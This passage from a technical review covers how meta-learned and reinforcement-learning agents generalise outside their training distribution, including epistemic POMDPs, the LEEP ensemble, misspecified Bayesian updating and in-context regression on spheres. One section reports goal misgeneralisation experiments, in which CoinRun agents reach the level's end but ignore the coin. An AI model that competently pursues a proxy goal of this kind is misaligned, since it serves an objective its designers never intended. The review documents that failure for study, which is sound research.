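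Under the game's rules, when the DQN's first guess is wrong, it repeats the guess and loses 20 points. Guessing at random after the first mistake reduces the average loss to about 8.8 points, and an agent that never repeats a label loses at most 9. If the first guess were wrong on one new picture in five, the DQN would lose an average of 4 points per picture, and each of the alternatives would lose less than 2. However, the researchers wrote both recovery rules by hand, so the experiment shows that the DQN lacks a way to recover from a wrong guess, but not how an agent could learn one.

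### Why memory or randomness alone does not help

An agent needs memory to rule out labels it has already tried, but memory alone isn't enough. Rahme's doctoral thesis, *Learning Algorithms for Intelligent Agents and Mechanisms* (2022), describes a test on four video games with many levels. A recurrent network was trained to predict the training level from the episode so far, and the policy received the network's internal summary as an extra input. The network identified training levels with over 99 per cent accuracy, but the policy did no better on new levels than one without memory. Rahme points out that the training levels were already fully visible, so memory had nothing to add.

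Memory-based meta-learning works when using the history helps the agent during training. In the guessing game, an experimenter could draw a new set of correct labels from the posterior for each episode. The network would then often guess wrongly in training and would get more reward by ruling out labels that had already failed. This amounts to training in the epistemic POMDP, which requires a way to sample from the posterior.

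Even a policy that is very likely to be optimal can do badly on average. Suppose that pressing a button earns 1 point in 99 per cent of the environments that fit the training data and loses 199 points in the rest. Always pressing it is the best policy in 99 per cent of these environments, yet it loses an average of 1 point per step across all of them. Pressing it at random half the time loses an average of 0.5 points, and never pressing it loses nothing. Ghosh and colleagues use this construction to prove that a policy can be optimal with probability arbitrarily close to 1 and still do worse than random behaviour.

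They also show that the best policy without memory may choose actions that are not the best in any environment. For example, an agent might be in either of two equally likely environments, each with the same two buttons. One button earns 1 point and the other loses 2, but the buttons' effects are swapped between the environments, and the agent doesn't know which environment it is in. Pressing either button loses 0.5 points on average, so an agent without memory should press neither. An agent with memory can press one, losing 0.5 points on average, and use the result to earn 1 point on every later step.

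Some standard algorithms reward a policy for acting more randomly everywhere. This can help in the guessing game, but it fails when the agent should be unsure only at certain points. In one of the paper's constructions, the agent walks down a branching path, and the goal is at either the far left or the far right. The best policy without memory picks a side at random at the first fork and keeps going that way, so it reaches the goal on half of its attempts. A deterministic policy without memory never reaches the goal if the goal is on the side it doesn't pick. With 21 forks, a policy that picks a side at random but also has a 10 per cent chance of a wrong turn at each later fork succeeds only about 6 per cent of the time.

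### LEEP

Nobody can compute the posterior over environments for a game that the agent sees as images. Ghosh and colleagues therefore propose an approximation called LEEP, short for linked ensembles for the epistemic POMDP. It trains several policies at once:

1. For each policy, draw levels at random from the training set, allowing repeats. Two hundred draws from 200 levels give about 127 different ones, so each policy misses some levels that others get.
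2. Train each policy on its own levels with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.
3. During training, penalise each policy for its Kullback–Leibler divergence from a combined policy.
4. At test time, act according to the combined policy. For each action, it takes the highest probability that any of the policies gives, then rescales these values to add up to 1.

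If three policies always go left and the fourth always goes right, the combined policy chooses each direction half the time, whereas a simple average would go left 75 per cent of the time. Where all four agree, the combined policy does what they do, so it is random mainly where they disagree. This is roughly what the branching path requires. But the combined policy has no memory, so it can't rule out a move that has just failed.

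The researchers tested LEEP on Procgen, a benchmark of games whose levels a program generates. For each of four games, they trained four policies on 200 levels and tested them on the full range of levels. Together, the four policies had as much play as a single PPO agent. Over five runs, LEEP scored significantly higher than PPO on new levels of Maze, Heist and Dodgeball. It matched PPO on BigFish, with less variation between runs. When the researchers cut the number of Maze training levels to 50, PPO's score on new levels fell during training to below that of the untrained policy, while LEEP's did not.

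An ensemble without the penalty did better than PPO but worse than LEEP, and so did LEEP with a simple average as its combined policy. Rahme's thesis gives average scores on new levels for different strengths of the penalty:

| Game | No penalty | Strength 1 | Strength 10 | Strength 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 5.78 | 6.53 | 6.54 | 5.70 |
| Heist | 3.30 | 3.73 | 3.65 | 3.15 |
| BigFish | 1.57 | 4.16 | 3.30 | 1.21 |
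| Dodgeball | 0.65 | 1.69 | 1.42 | 1.64 |

The penalty clearly helps in BigFish and Dodgeball, but the differences in Heist are within the reported margins of error. In Maze, the score rose from 5.11 with one policy to 5.85 with two, 6.53 with four and 6.91 with eight. Each policy received the same number of updates, so the larger ensembles also had more training in total.

These gains are weaker support for the theory than they look. Ghosh calls LEEP "only a crude approximation", and every environment it samples is made up entirely of training levels. A policy that is perfect on all the training levels is therefore optimal in every sampled environment, and it incurs no penalty if all four copies adopt it. In the zookeeper example, LEEP's ideal solution would still be to trust the map. LEEP's advantage must therefore come from how training proceeds before it reaches that solution. A copy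 that has memorised a level is probably penalised because copies that never trained on that level still disagree with it, and this slows memorisation.

### Where the prior comes in

The guarantee for the epistemic POMDP holds only if the true environment is drawn from the prior, and nobody can write down a realistic prior over all the ways a game or a zoo might work. Training data rule out some environments, but the prior determines how much weight the others get. Two people could agree that the robot reads every training map correctly and still disagree about new maps because their priors differ. If one expects it to read 98 per cent of new maps correctly and the other expects 80 per cent, the first would choose the map and the second the windows.

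Part of the argument does not depend on the prior. In the guessing game, trying the labels in order is never worse than repeating the top label, whatever the correct label is. If the first guess is right, neither strategy is penalised, and if it is wrong, trying another label can only help. The zookeeper has no such safe choice, because looking through the windows is worse whenever the robot would have read the map correctly. The argument proves that the best training policy can be wrong for new tasks, but identifying the right policy requires further assumptions.

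An experimenter can sometimes measure how reliably the robot reads new maps, rather than assume it, by keeping some zoos out of training and checking how many of their maps the robot reads correctly. This works for zoos from the same source. It is harder in a long game, where the agent would need a separate estimate of its reliability for each kind of situation.

### Language-model agents

*Beyond Markovian* (2025) applies similar reasoning to language models. It examines when a model that solves problems step by step should go back, reconsider an earlier step and try another. Ordinary reinforcement learning has an optimal policy that never does this. A model that has learned the answers to its training problems gains nothing by exploring a wrong path, and correcting the error takes extra text. Even if longer answers aren't penalised, going back is at best as good as being right the first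 time, so training may never produce it. The paper proposes treating the problem as a Bayes-adaptive MDP, in which a failed attempt is useful because it provides evidence, as a wrong label does in the guessing game.

*ECHO* (2026) applies a similar argument to language-model agents that act over several turns and get new evidence after each one. It proves that for any number of turns d, there is a problem that an agent can always solve if it uses its belief about the task, but that any policy ignoring this belief solves with probability at most 2^(1−d). With 11 turns, that is less than 0.1 per cent. The theorem doesn't show how common such problems are. *Align While Search* (2025) uses the Bayes-adaptive model for agents in simulated homes. The agents receive descriptions of what they can see and have to work out where objects are and how the environment behaves.

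The uncertainty in these multi-turn problems often has a different source from the zookeeper robot's. The robot is unsure because it has seen too few maps, and with enough training it could learn to read them all. An agent looking for keys in an unfamiliar home would still have to search after unlimited training, because nothing it can see at the start shows where they are. Ordinary training can teach this agent to search because it faces the same uncertainty in the training homes. The robot's uncertainty disappears during training, so it gets no practice in dealing with it.

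## What does theory predict for tasks outside the training distribution?

The zookeeper robot's new zoos come from the same source as its training zoos, so more training would gradually fill the gaps in its knowledge. It wouldn't help with a task outside the support, because the source never produces such a task. To predict how an agent will handle one, we have to separate the Bayesian solution from the network that approximates it. Bayes' rule usually gives a definite forecast even when every hypothesis is wrong, and statisticians have worked out how such forecasts behave in the long run. But training pushes a network towards those forecasts only on the histories that occur in training, and a new task may produce others.

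### Certainty about the wrong coin

Suppose an agent with the two-coin prior, which allows only biases of 0.2 and 0.8, observes tosses of a coin with a bias of 0.6. In 100 tosses, heads outnumber tails by 20 on average. Each surplus head multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.8 coin by four, so a surplus of 20 brings them to about a trillion to one.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence determines which hypothesis wins. For a true bias p and a hypothesis with bias q, it is

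D(p, q) = p ln(p / q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p) / (1 − q))

This is the average extra log loss per toss from forecasting q when the truth is p. With p = 0.6, it is 0.105 nats for the 0.8 coin and 0.382 nats for the 0.2 coin. The log odds in favour of the 0.8 coin grow by the difference, 0.277 nats per toss on average, so the posterior probability eventually concentrates on the coin with the smaller divergence.

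Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that under certain conditions the posterior ends up confined to a set he called the *asymptotic carrier*. As *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009) explains, this set contains the hypotheses in the support of the prior with the smallest divergence from the true source.

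The agent's forecast for heads therefore approaches 0.8, and the agent keeps losing about 0.105 nats per toss until the episode ends. If the 0.6 coin had made up 1 in 1,000 of the training tasks, the bound from prior weight would have limited the total loss to 6.9 nats. Without that coin in training, the agent passes that total after about 66 tosses and has lost about 105 nats after 1,000.

The agent would do better on this coin if it ignored the tosses and always gave heads a probability of 0.5, which would lose only 0.020 nats per toss. For any true bias between about 0.34 and 0.66, the agent's first forecast is better than the ones it ends up making.

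The usual guarantee of convergence, Joseph Doob's consistency theorem of 1949, doesn't cover this coin. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) points out that the theorem leaves out a set of sequences that have zero probability under the agent's prior. An endless series of tosses with 60 per cent heads belongs to that set, because the two-coin agent is sure that the proportion of heads will settle at 20 or 80 per cent.

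### A fair coin and two wrong beliefs

If the true coin is fair, both hypotheses have a divergence of 0.223 nats, so neither fits better. The agent still usually becomes confident in one of them, because its belief depends on the surplus of heads over tails, which drifts further from zero as the tosses accumulate. After 100 tosses the surplus is typically about ten in one direction or the other, which gives odds of about a million to one. In about 76 per cent of 100-toss episodes, the agent is more than 99 per cent sure of one of the two coins.

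The surplus is certain to return to zero eventually, and the agent's belief then changes. But the average wait for a return is infinite, so a false belief can easily outlast an episode. Berk gave a similar example, in which the posterior never settles on a fixed division of belief among the closest hypotheses.

This agent's forecasts get worse as it sees more evidence. Its first forecast is 0.5, the correct probability, which gives an average loss of 0.693 nats. Once it is sure of either coin, its average loss rises to 0.916 nats.

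*Bayesian plug–in estimators and model selection* (2025) calls this "Berk's paradox" and illustrates it with a fair coin and two equally distant hypotheses, one with a bias of 0.45 and the other, by symmetry, with a bias of 0.55. The agent also becomes certain of a wrong bias here, though more slowly, and then loses only 0.005 nats per toss. Its confidence is therefore a poor guide to the size of its error.

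### When a wrong set of hypotheses predicts well

The long-run loss depends on how close the nearest hypothesis is to the truth. The agent with ten evenly spaced training coins, which settles on 0.45 when the true bias is 0.437, loses about 0.0003 nats per toss. At that rate, it would need about 20,000 tosses to lose 6.9 nats, the most it could lose on a coin with a prior weight of 1 in 1,000, so the missing coin hardly matters in an ordinary episode.

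A similar result holds for many other sources. Let h be the smallest divergence per step between the true source and any hypothesis. *Posterior Convergence of Nonparametric Binary and Poisson Regression Under Possible Misspecifications* (2020) uses a theory in which the squared total-variation distance between the Bayesian forecast and the correct one is eventually at most 4h. If h = 0.0001, the total-variation distance is eventually at most 0.02.

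The smallest divergence can be zero when every hypothesis is wrong. Suppose a coin always lands heads for its first ten tosses and then behaves like the 0.8 coin. This source is outside the support of the two-coin prior. But the agent soon becomes sure that it has the 0.8 coin, and after the tenth toss its forecasts are almost exactly right.

Berk's theorem assumes that the observations are independent draws from one distribution, and *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* describes its restrictions on the hypotheses as rather strong. Kleijn and van der Vaart extended the theory to much richer sets of hypotheses in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (2006). How fast their posterior concentrates depends on the complexity of the set and on the prior weight near the closest hypotheses. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified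 Models* (2013) shows with two examples that having the closest hypothesis in the prior's support is not enough by itself to guarantee concentration.

### A failure of Bayesian regression

*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) reports such a failure in an ordinary regression problem, where the learner has to predict y from x. In about half of the data, x is a random number between −1 and 1, and y is noise around zero. In the other half, x and y are both exactly zero. The learner averages over polynomials of degree 0 to 50 and wrongly assumes that the noise is the same at every x.

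The best curve is the flat line y = 0, which belongs to the simplest model and has substantial prior weight. Yet with 100 data points, the Bayesian average was a wavy curve that predicted y badly. In the main experiments, which used many independent inputs instead of polynomials, the posterior shifted towards ever more complex models as the data increased. Without the noise-free points, the standard method worked very well.

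The noise-free points make standard Bayesian updating fail because no single model can be confident at x = 0 and uncertain elsewhere, while a mixture of wavy curves can if the curves agree near zero and disagree everywhere else. The mixture therefore has a lower log loss than the closest single model, even though its average curve is further from the truth. Grünwald and van Ommen call this *hypercompression*, and they say standard Bayesian updating is fine for anyone who cares only about log loss. It fails here because success is measured by squared error.

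They recommend slower updating. In their method, SafeBayes, the posterior is proportional to

prior × likelihood^η

where η is a *learning rate* that the method estimates from the data. Setting η to 1 gives Bayes' rule, and setting it to 0 means never learning. In the polynomial example, SafeBayes chose about 0.4 and predicted well. With η = 0.4 in the two-coin game, each surplus head would multiply the odds by 1.74 instead of 4. The agent would take longer to become certain of the 0.8 coin, but it still could not learn that the bias was 0.6.

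Memory-based meta-learning doesn't teach this caution, because training rewards updating at the full rate, which gives the lowest log loss when test tasks come from the training distribution. Grünwald and van Ommen say that further study is needed to determine whether such failures occur in real data.

### When actions change the evidence

Economists use Berk's theorem to study people with mistaken beliefs. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) states the theorem for exogenous learning, where the agent's actions don't affect its data. If the actions do affect the data, they can change which hypothesis fits best.

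Suppose an agent believes that one of two slot machines pays with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2, but doesn't know which is which. In fact, A pays with probability 0.4 and B with probability 0.3. When the agent plays A, it sees a payout rate closer to 0.2 than to 0.8, so it gradually concludes that B is the 0.8 machine. It then plays B, sees a rate that is also closer to 0.2, and returns to A.

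This cycle never ends. If the agent always plays the machine it currently favours, it plays A two-thirds of the time in the long run, because each play of B moves the agent's log odds twice as far on average as a play of A. It earns about 0.367 points per step. An agent that compared the two machines' average payouts over a long trial would find that A pays more and would then earn 0.4 points per step.

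*Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) analyses this kind of feedback. At any time, the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses that fit nearly best given how often the agent has taken each action so far. When those frequencies change, the best-fitting hypotheses can change too.

### Histories that add nothing to the loss

All of this describes exact Bayesian updating, which a trained network only approximates. The expected excess loss that Genewein and colleagues use to measure the gap is a sum over histories:

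excess loss = Σ_h P(h) × D(h)

where P(h) is the probability that history h occurs in training, and D(h) is the divergence between the Bayesian forecast after that history and the network's. If P(h) is zero, the whole term is zero, however large D(h) is. Two networks can therefore both have the lowest possible training loss and still make opposite forecasts after h.

Bayes' rule may not give an answer for tasks outside the training distribution. Suppose one training coin always lands heads and the other always lands tails. If the agent sees a head and then a tail, neither coin could have produced that sequence, so the formula for the posterior becomes zero divided by zero. Ortega and colleagues avoid this in their theory by requiring every hypothesis to specify a forecast after any sequence of observations, including an impossible one. A network will also return some forecast after such a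 sequence, but training did nothing to make that forecast good.

A new task doesn't always produce new histories. The two-coin distribution gives every finite sequence of tosses a positive probability, so any history produced by a coin with bias 0.6 could also occur in training. But some of these histories are very rare there. Only about one training episode in 860,000 contains exactly 60 heads in 100 tosses. The Bayesian forecast after such a history is 0.8, but an error there adds almost nothing to the training loss because the history is so rare.

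The network's forecast then depends on what its memory stores. If it stores only the surplus of heads over tails, 60 heads and 40 tails produce the same state as 20 heads and no tails. The network often reaches a surplus of 20 in training with the 0.8 coin, so it will forecast 0.8, which matches the forecast from Bayes' rule. If it stores both counts, the state (60, 40) almost never occurs in training, and the forecast could be 0.8, 0.6 or something else. Both designs can be optimal on the training distribution.

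The architecture, the optimiser and any regularisation determine what the network does where the training loss has little or no influence. In the regression experiments of Raventós and colleagues, for example, weight decay and network size could both shift the task diversity threshold. The Bayesian account can provide a standard of comparison for such cases, but predicting the network's behaviour also requires a theory of how networks extrapolate.

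### Episodes longer than those in training

Longer episodes raise the same problem even when the task is familiar. Suppose a network trains on episodes of 100 tosses, with all biases between 0 and 1 equally likely, and its memory counts heads and tails. In one version the counters can grow without limit, and in the other each counter stops at 100. The last forecast in training comes after 99 tosses, before any counter can reach 100, so both versions have the same training loss.

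If both versions then run for 500 tosses of a coin with bias 0.8, they receive about 400 heads and 100 tails. The version with unlimited counters forecasts heads with probability 0.80, but the other forecasts 0.50 because both its counters are at 100. The first forecast clearly fits Bayes' rule better, but there was no reason in training to prefer the version that produces it. Real recurrent networks don't have such tidy counters, but the same problem can arise in them.

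The right answer can also depend on the length of the episode. In the PTW sequences of Genewein and colleagues, the probability of a change after toss 128 is 0.5 if the sequence has 256 tosses. With 512 tosses it is 0.25, because a change after toss 128 can then occur only if there is also one at the new midpoint, after toss 256. A network trained on 256 tosses therefore has the wrong prior for longer sequences. Genewein and colleagues note this slight shift in their own tests, where the networks did worse on sequences longer than those in training.

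An acting agent may also have planned for the wrong episode length. In the two-arm game where B is good in 1 case out of 100, an agent trained on 100-step episodes may keep playing A if an episode continues to 200 steps, whereas an agent trained on 200-step episodes would have tried B first.

### Goals that always agreed in training

Training return, like training loss, does not determine how an agent will behave outside the training tasks. Two policies that behave identically in every training task earn the same return, even if they would pursue different goals elsewhere. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) showed that an agent can keep its skills in a new environment but use them to pursue the wrong goal.

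Their main example is CoinRun, a platform game whose levels a program generates. The agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only reward. In training, the coin was always next to a wall at the right-hand end of the level, but in the tests it could be anywhere the agent could reach. The agents, which were networks without memory, still reached the right-hand end competently but generally ignored the coin.

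An agent that ignores the coin may still run into it by accident. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up on the same game, measured how often this happens. After training on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, an agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels where the coin was placed at random. A baseline agent that ignored the coin got it in 55.50 per cent, so most of the trained agent's apparent success was luck. The follow-up suggests that the small difference may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding hazards. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original result. When the coin was in the middle of the level, the agent typically ignored it and continued to the end.

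Training on more levels of the same kind could not have corrected this. "Get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" predict the same rewards in every training level, so a Bayesian learner would keep the odds its prior gave them. The network has no explicit prior over goals, so the biases of its architecture and training algorithm determine which goal it learns. Langosco and colleagues expect these biases to favour goals that depend on simpler features or give more frequent feedback than the intended goal.

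Different parts of one agent can learn different goals. The training algorithm uses an *actor*, which chooses actions, and a *critic*, which estimates how much reward will follow. The critic gave its highest values to positions at the end wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. An actor with the same goal as the critic would have stopped at the wall, but this one kept moving right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall.

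In another experiment, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. The researchers then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, excluding those where the red line blocked the way. The training gave the agent no way to tell whether the colour or the shape mattered, but someone who wanted the agent to find lines would call this a failure.

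An agent can learn the wrong goal even if that goal and the intended one don't agree perfectly in training. In a game with keys and chests, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up one key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the test levels had twice as many keys as chests, the agent still made detours to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. The training return may have slightly favoured the intended goal, but the theory doesn't predict how large the difference must be for the agent to learn that goal. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the problem.

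Langosco and colleagues use a Bayesian comparison to distinguish an agent that pursues the wrong goal from one that has lost its skill. They calculate how probable the agent's path is under a mixture of goal-seeking agents and under a mixture of arbitrary policies. In a small grid world, they moved the goal and considered an agent that went straight to the old location. The comparison gave a probability of 0.9999 that its path came from a goal-seeking agent. The probability was 0.07 for a policy that got stuck when its starting point moved. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in large environments and that a useful prior over goals is hard to choose.

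When training doesn't settle whether the goal is the coin or the right-hand end, the epistemic POMDP of Ghosh and colleagues suggests that an agent should treat both as possible and, if it can, get the coin on its way to the end. If the detour loses the agent 1 point and the reward is 10 points, the detour is worthwhile when the agent thinks there is more than a 1 in 10 chance that the coin matters. Ordinary training can't teach the agent to make this detour, because the agent never has to choose between the coin and the right-hand end during training.

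### Bounds on the loss under task shift

The bound from prior weight and the regret bound for posterior sampling both become infinite when a test task has zero probability in training. Another approach bounds the average loss using the distance between the test and training distributions.

Liu (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, bounds how much the expected return can fall between an agent's n training tasks and the test tasks. Each reward is between 0 and 1, and a reward k steps ahead counts only γ^k as much as an immediate one, where γ is less than 1. The expected fall is at most

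[√(2D) + √(2 × I₁ / n) + √(2 × I₂)] / (1 − γ)

D is the distance term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the training environment relative to the test environment. I₁ measures how much the trained agent depends on the particular tasks in its training sample, and I₂ measures how much, on average, its adapted policy reveals about the current task. Both are *mutual information*, the amount one quantity reveals about another, measured here in nats. Adding training tasks reduces the middle term but not D.

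No return can exceed 1 / (1 − γ), so the bound guarantees nothing once the sum in brackets reaches 1. The distance term alone reaches 1 when D is half a nat. Suppose a fraction q of the test tasks are unlike anything in training and the rest come from the training distribution. Then D is −ln(1 − q), and the bound guarantees nothing once about 39 per cent of the test tasks are new. With 10 per cent new tasks, the distance term still allows the agent to lose 46 per cent of the largest possible return. A simpler argument gives a tighter limit, since even an agent that earned nothing on the new tasks would lose at most 10 per cent of the largest possible return on average.

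D can also be large when the agent has already trained on the test task. If an agent trains on both the 0.2 coin and the 0.8 coin and the test uses only the 0.8 coin, D is about 41 nats over 100 tosses, although the agent knows that coin well. Liu therefore derives a separate bound for broad training followed by a narrower test. This bound suggests that adding training tasks only weakly related to the test tasks helps little and may even weaken the guarantee.

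The last term can make the bound uninformative even when training and test tasks come from the same distribution. If there are two equally likely tasks and the agent's adapted policy reveals which one it is in, I₂ is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, and the last term alone exceeds the largest possible return. Meta-learning is supposed to teach agents to adapt in this way.

Liu's distance term makes it possible to trace a shift to its cause. The term is at most the divergence between the starting states plus, for every step of the episode, the largest divergence between the transitions and rewards. The total-variation bound of Simchowitz and colleagues compares whole priors and doesn't separate these parts. The distance term also lets Liu's bound cover a new task that is very similar to a training task. If an agent trains only on a coin with bias 0.8 and meets one with bias 0.79, D is about 0.03 nats over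 100 tosses, and the distance term allows a loss of at most 25 per cent of the largest possible return. If the new coin has a bias of 0.6, then from the sixth toss onwards the bound no longer limits the loss.

The shift in CoinRun is far too large for this kind of guarantee. If the coin still appears at the right-hand end in 1 out of 50 test levels and the levels are otherwise unchanged, D is ln 50, or 3.9 nats, which is nearly eight times the value at which the bound becomes uninformative.

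## How do trained agents behave on tasks outside the training distribution?

Theory doesn't predict much of what a trained network will do on an unfamiliar task, so researchers have to test it. The clearest results come from small experiments, where researchers know the whole training distribution and can check that a test task lies outside it. With larger agents, they often know only that the task was not in the training set. Outsiders who test a commercial language model usually don't know whether the task was in its training set.

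### Coins that change at unexpected times

Genewein and colleagues trained networks on sequences of tosses in which the coin changes, then tested them on a new pattern of changes. In the test, each coin lasted between 1 and 256 tosses, with every length equally likely.

Whether this pattern is out of distribution depends on the training data. LIN gives some probability to every way of dividing a sequence, so for networks trained on it, only the frequency of the patterns changed. PTW allows only divisions that come from repeated halving. Under PTW, a single change after toss 37 of 256 requires nine stretches, with seven extra changes between almost identical coins. Nearly all the new patterns are therefore outside PTW's support.

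The networks trained on LIN data did about as well on the new sequences as the LIN algorithm. The networks trained on PTW data did slightly better than the PTW algorithm, and those that had matched it most closely on PTW data tended to be the least robust. A network that imperfectly approximates PTW can outperform it here because PTW's forecasts are optimal only when its assumptions hold. This doesn't justify preferring badly trained networks, because their errors may not help on the next unfamiliar pattern.

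Genewein and colleagues also tested networks trained on sequences of 256 tosses on sequences of up to 4,096. All the architectures fell further behind the exact algorithm as the sequences got longer, but their forecasts stayed reasonably good, and the recurrent networks' memories did not break down. LSTMs performed best, with or without an added stack. In one example with 512 tosses of a single coin, the transformer's predictions were worse from toss 256 onwards, where its training sequences had ended.

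Some of the loss on longer sequences comes from the prior. In the same 512-toss example, the LSTM's loss was highest around tosses 128 and 384. In training, a change was most likely after toss 128, and the LSTM apparently made predictions as if another were likely 256 tosses later. To measure this effect, Genewein and colleagues trained networks on 32 tosses and tested them on shorter and longer sequences. In both cases, these networks did worse than networks trained on the length being tested. Shorter sequences don't require more memory, so the worse results there probably come from the wrong prior.

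### Regression on the far side of a sphere

*When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (Goddard, Smith and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a transformer can solve tasks from a region entirely excluded from training. As in the experiments of Raventós and colleagues, each task is a vector w, and the output for an input x is w·x. Here w has ten entries and length 1, so the possible tasks form the surface of a sphere.

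The researchers chose one point on the sphere as the pole and trained the transformer only on vectors within an angle φ of it. A φ of 90° covers half the sphere, and a φ of 180° covers all of it. Vectors at an angle greater than φ from the pole are outside the training distribution. The researchers then gave the transformer up to 50 examples from a new task and measured its error in narrow bands at increasing distances from the pole.

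When φ was below about 120°, the transformer was accurate inside the cap and got worse outside it. Above 120°, it was about equally accurate everywhere, even near the opposite pole. Adding noise with a variance of 0.25 to the outputs raised this threshold to about 135°.

The missing region is smaller than these angles suggest. In ten dimensions, most of a sphere's surface lies near the equator, so a 120° cap covers about 94 per cent of it and a 135° cap more than 99 per cent. But high-dimensional geometry cannot be the whole explanation, because the threshold was also close to 120° in three dimensions, where a 120° cap covers only 75 per cent of the surface.

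The missing tasks are also far from the training tasks. With a 120° cap, the nearest training vector to the opposite pole is 60° away. Goddard and colleagues argue that a Bayesian predictor with this prior could do no better than choose the nearest vector in the cap. At the opposite pole this would give a squared error of 1, the same as always predicting zero. A posterior mean can do better, because an average of several vectors can lie inside the sphere, but its squared error at the opposite pole could not fall below 0.25, and the transformer's was far lower.

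The transformer therefore had not learned the Bayesian solution for its training tasks. This probably raised its training loss only slightly. Without noise, ten examples determine w exactly, whatever the prior, so from then on the Bayesian solution makes the same predictions on every training task as *ordinary least squares*, which fits w to the examples without a prior. The prior helps only while there are fewer than ten examples, and it helps less when the cap is large, because a large cap does little to narrow down where w is.

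The results inside the cap fit this explanation. Transformers trained on small caps beat least squares when given only a few examples. Those trained on caps above the threshold performed much like least squares, although their error did not fall exactly to zero after ten examples.

### The number of tasks and the region they cover

A training set can be diverse because it contains many tasks or because its tasks cover a large region. Goddard and colleagues varied both, training 480 transformers on caps of 15° to 180° with between 4 and 2,048 tasks. They counted a normalised error below 0.01 as success and found three phases:

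| Training tasks | New tasks inside the cap | Tasks on the far side |
|---|---|---|
| Too few for the size of the cap | Fails | Fails |
| Many, in a small cap | Succeeds | Fails |
| Many, in a large cap | Succeeds | Succeeds |

The transformer in the top row had learned its training tasks but could not solve others, even from the same cap. Transformers trained on few tasks from a large cap did badly on new tasks from that cap, which suggests that the density of tasks matters. Spreading 16 tasks over a larger region widens the gaps between them, so covering more of the sphere helps only if there are enough tasks to fill it.

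Raventós and colleagues needed more tasks when each task had more dimensions, but Goddard and colleagues found that the threshold angle hardly changed with the number of dimensions and was about the same for transformers with two, three and ten layers. The threshold was not 120° in every problem they tested. It was about 135° in a classification problem, and about 60° or 135° for a small nonlinear function, depending on how they drew the function's parameters.

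### New combinations of familiar tasks

*The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proves that some networks can solve tasks with zero density in training. In a simple version of the setting, every training task depends on only the first input or only the second, so the training vectors have the form (a, 0) or (0, b). A test vector (a, b) with both entries nonzero could not have appeared in training.

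The theorem concerns a one-layer transformer with *linear attention*, a simplified form of attention that is easier to analyse. It makes its prediction in three steps:

1. Multiply each example input by its output and average the results. With standard normal inputs, this average approaches w as the number of examples grows.
2. Multiply the average by a matrix learned in training.
3. Take the product of the result with the new input.

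The best matrix depends on the training tasks only through their covariance, which is how much the entries of w vary and whether they vary together. Tasks that use one input or the other can have the same covariance as tasks that use both inputs independently. The network then learns the same matrix from either set of tasks, so it can solve tasks that use both inputs even if it was trained only on tasks that use one.

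A Bayesian predictor with the original prior would do worse than linear attention on a mixed task, because it would settle on one input and ignore the other. On the training tasks, it would do better than linear attention when there were few examples, because its prior assumes that only one input matters. Linear attention cannot represent this predictor, and that failure of realisability allows it to generalise.

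Kwon and colleagues prove the result for any number of such subspaces, where each subspace is the set of vectors that one kind of training task can use. The test vector can be any linear combination of the training vectors (their *span*). As the number of examples grows without limit, the error falls to the variance of the noise, σ², which no predictor can remove.

If the test vectors lie in a subspace at an angle θ to the training span, the error instead approaches

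q sin²(θ) + σ²

where q is the number of dimensions in the span. With q = 10 and no noise, an angle of 30° gives an error of 2.5, and an angle of 90° gives an error of 10, the same as always predicting zero. In the simple version, the network would ignore a third input that never mattered in training, however many examples showed that it now did.

The proofs describe the best possible one-layer network, but trained GPT-2 models behaved the same way in experiments. Their error approached zero for test vectors inside the span and stayed close to the predicted value for those outside it. Kwon and colleagues also trained transformers on functions that were each a multiple of one of three basic curves, and these transformers had low error on blends of the three. When training used only one of the curves, the error grew as the test function became less like that curve.

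Kwon and colleagues conclude that in-context learning only appears to generalise out of distribution, since the test tasks lie in the span of the training tasks. This cannot fully explain the sphere experiment, where transformers trained on small caps failed on the far side even though the vectors in a 15° cap span all ten dimensions. The theorem shows that lying in the span is enough for linear attention with very long inputs, but it is not enough for every transformer.

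In all of these experiments, the new tasks need the same algorithm as the old ones. Least squares works for a vector anywhere on the sphere, and the same three steps of linear attention work for one input or two. A network forecasting a changing coin has to count recent tosses and give older ones less weight, no matter when the changes come. A network that has learned the algorithm can therefore succeed on a task it was not trained on. Tasks that need a different algorithm are harder. Goddard and colleagues cite work by Yadlowsky and colleagues in which the relation between examples and answers changed between training and test, and transformers largely failed even after training on diverse tasks.

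### Agents that search in the wrong place

An agent that has to act may fail to collect the evidence that a familiar algorithm would need. *On the Practical Consistency of Meta-Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Xiong, Zintgraf and colleagues, 2021) tests trained agents on a set of tasks that had zero probability in training. It compares RL² and VariBAD, which adapt through memory, with MAML, which adapts by changing its weights.

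In the simplest setting, the agent starts at the centre of a circle and has to find a goal on the edge. The researchers trained it with goals in one quarter of the edge and tested it with goals in another. In a harder version, the agent gets a reward only when it is close to the goal. Other tests used two simulated running robots, the cheetah and the ant. Some changed the speed at which the cheetah had to run, some rewarded it for running as far as possible in one direction, and some switched between the two robots.

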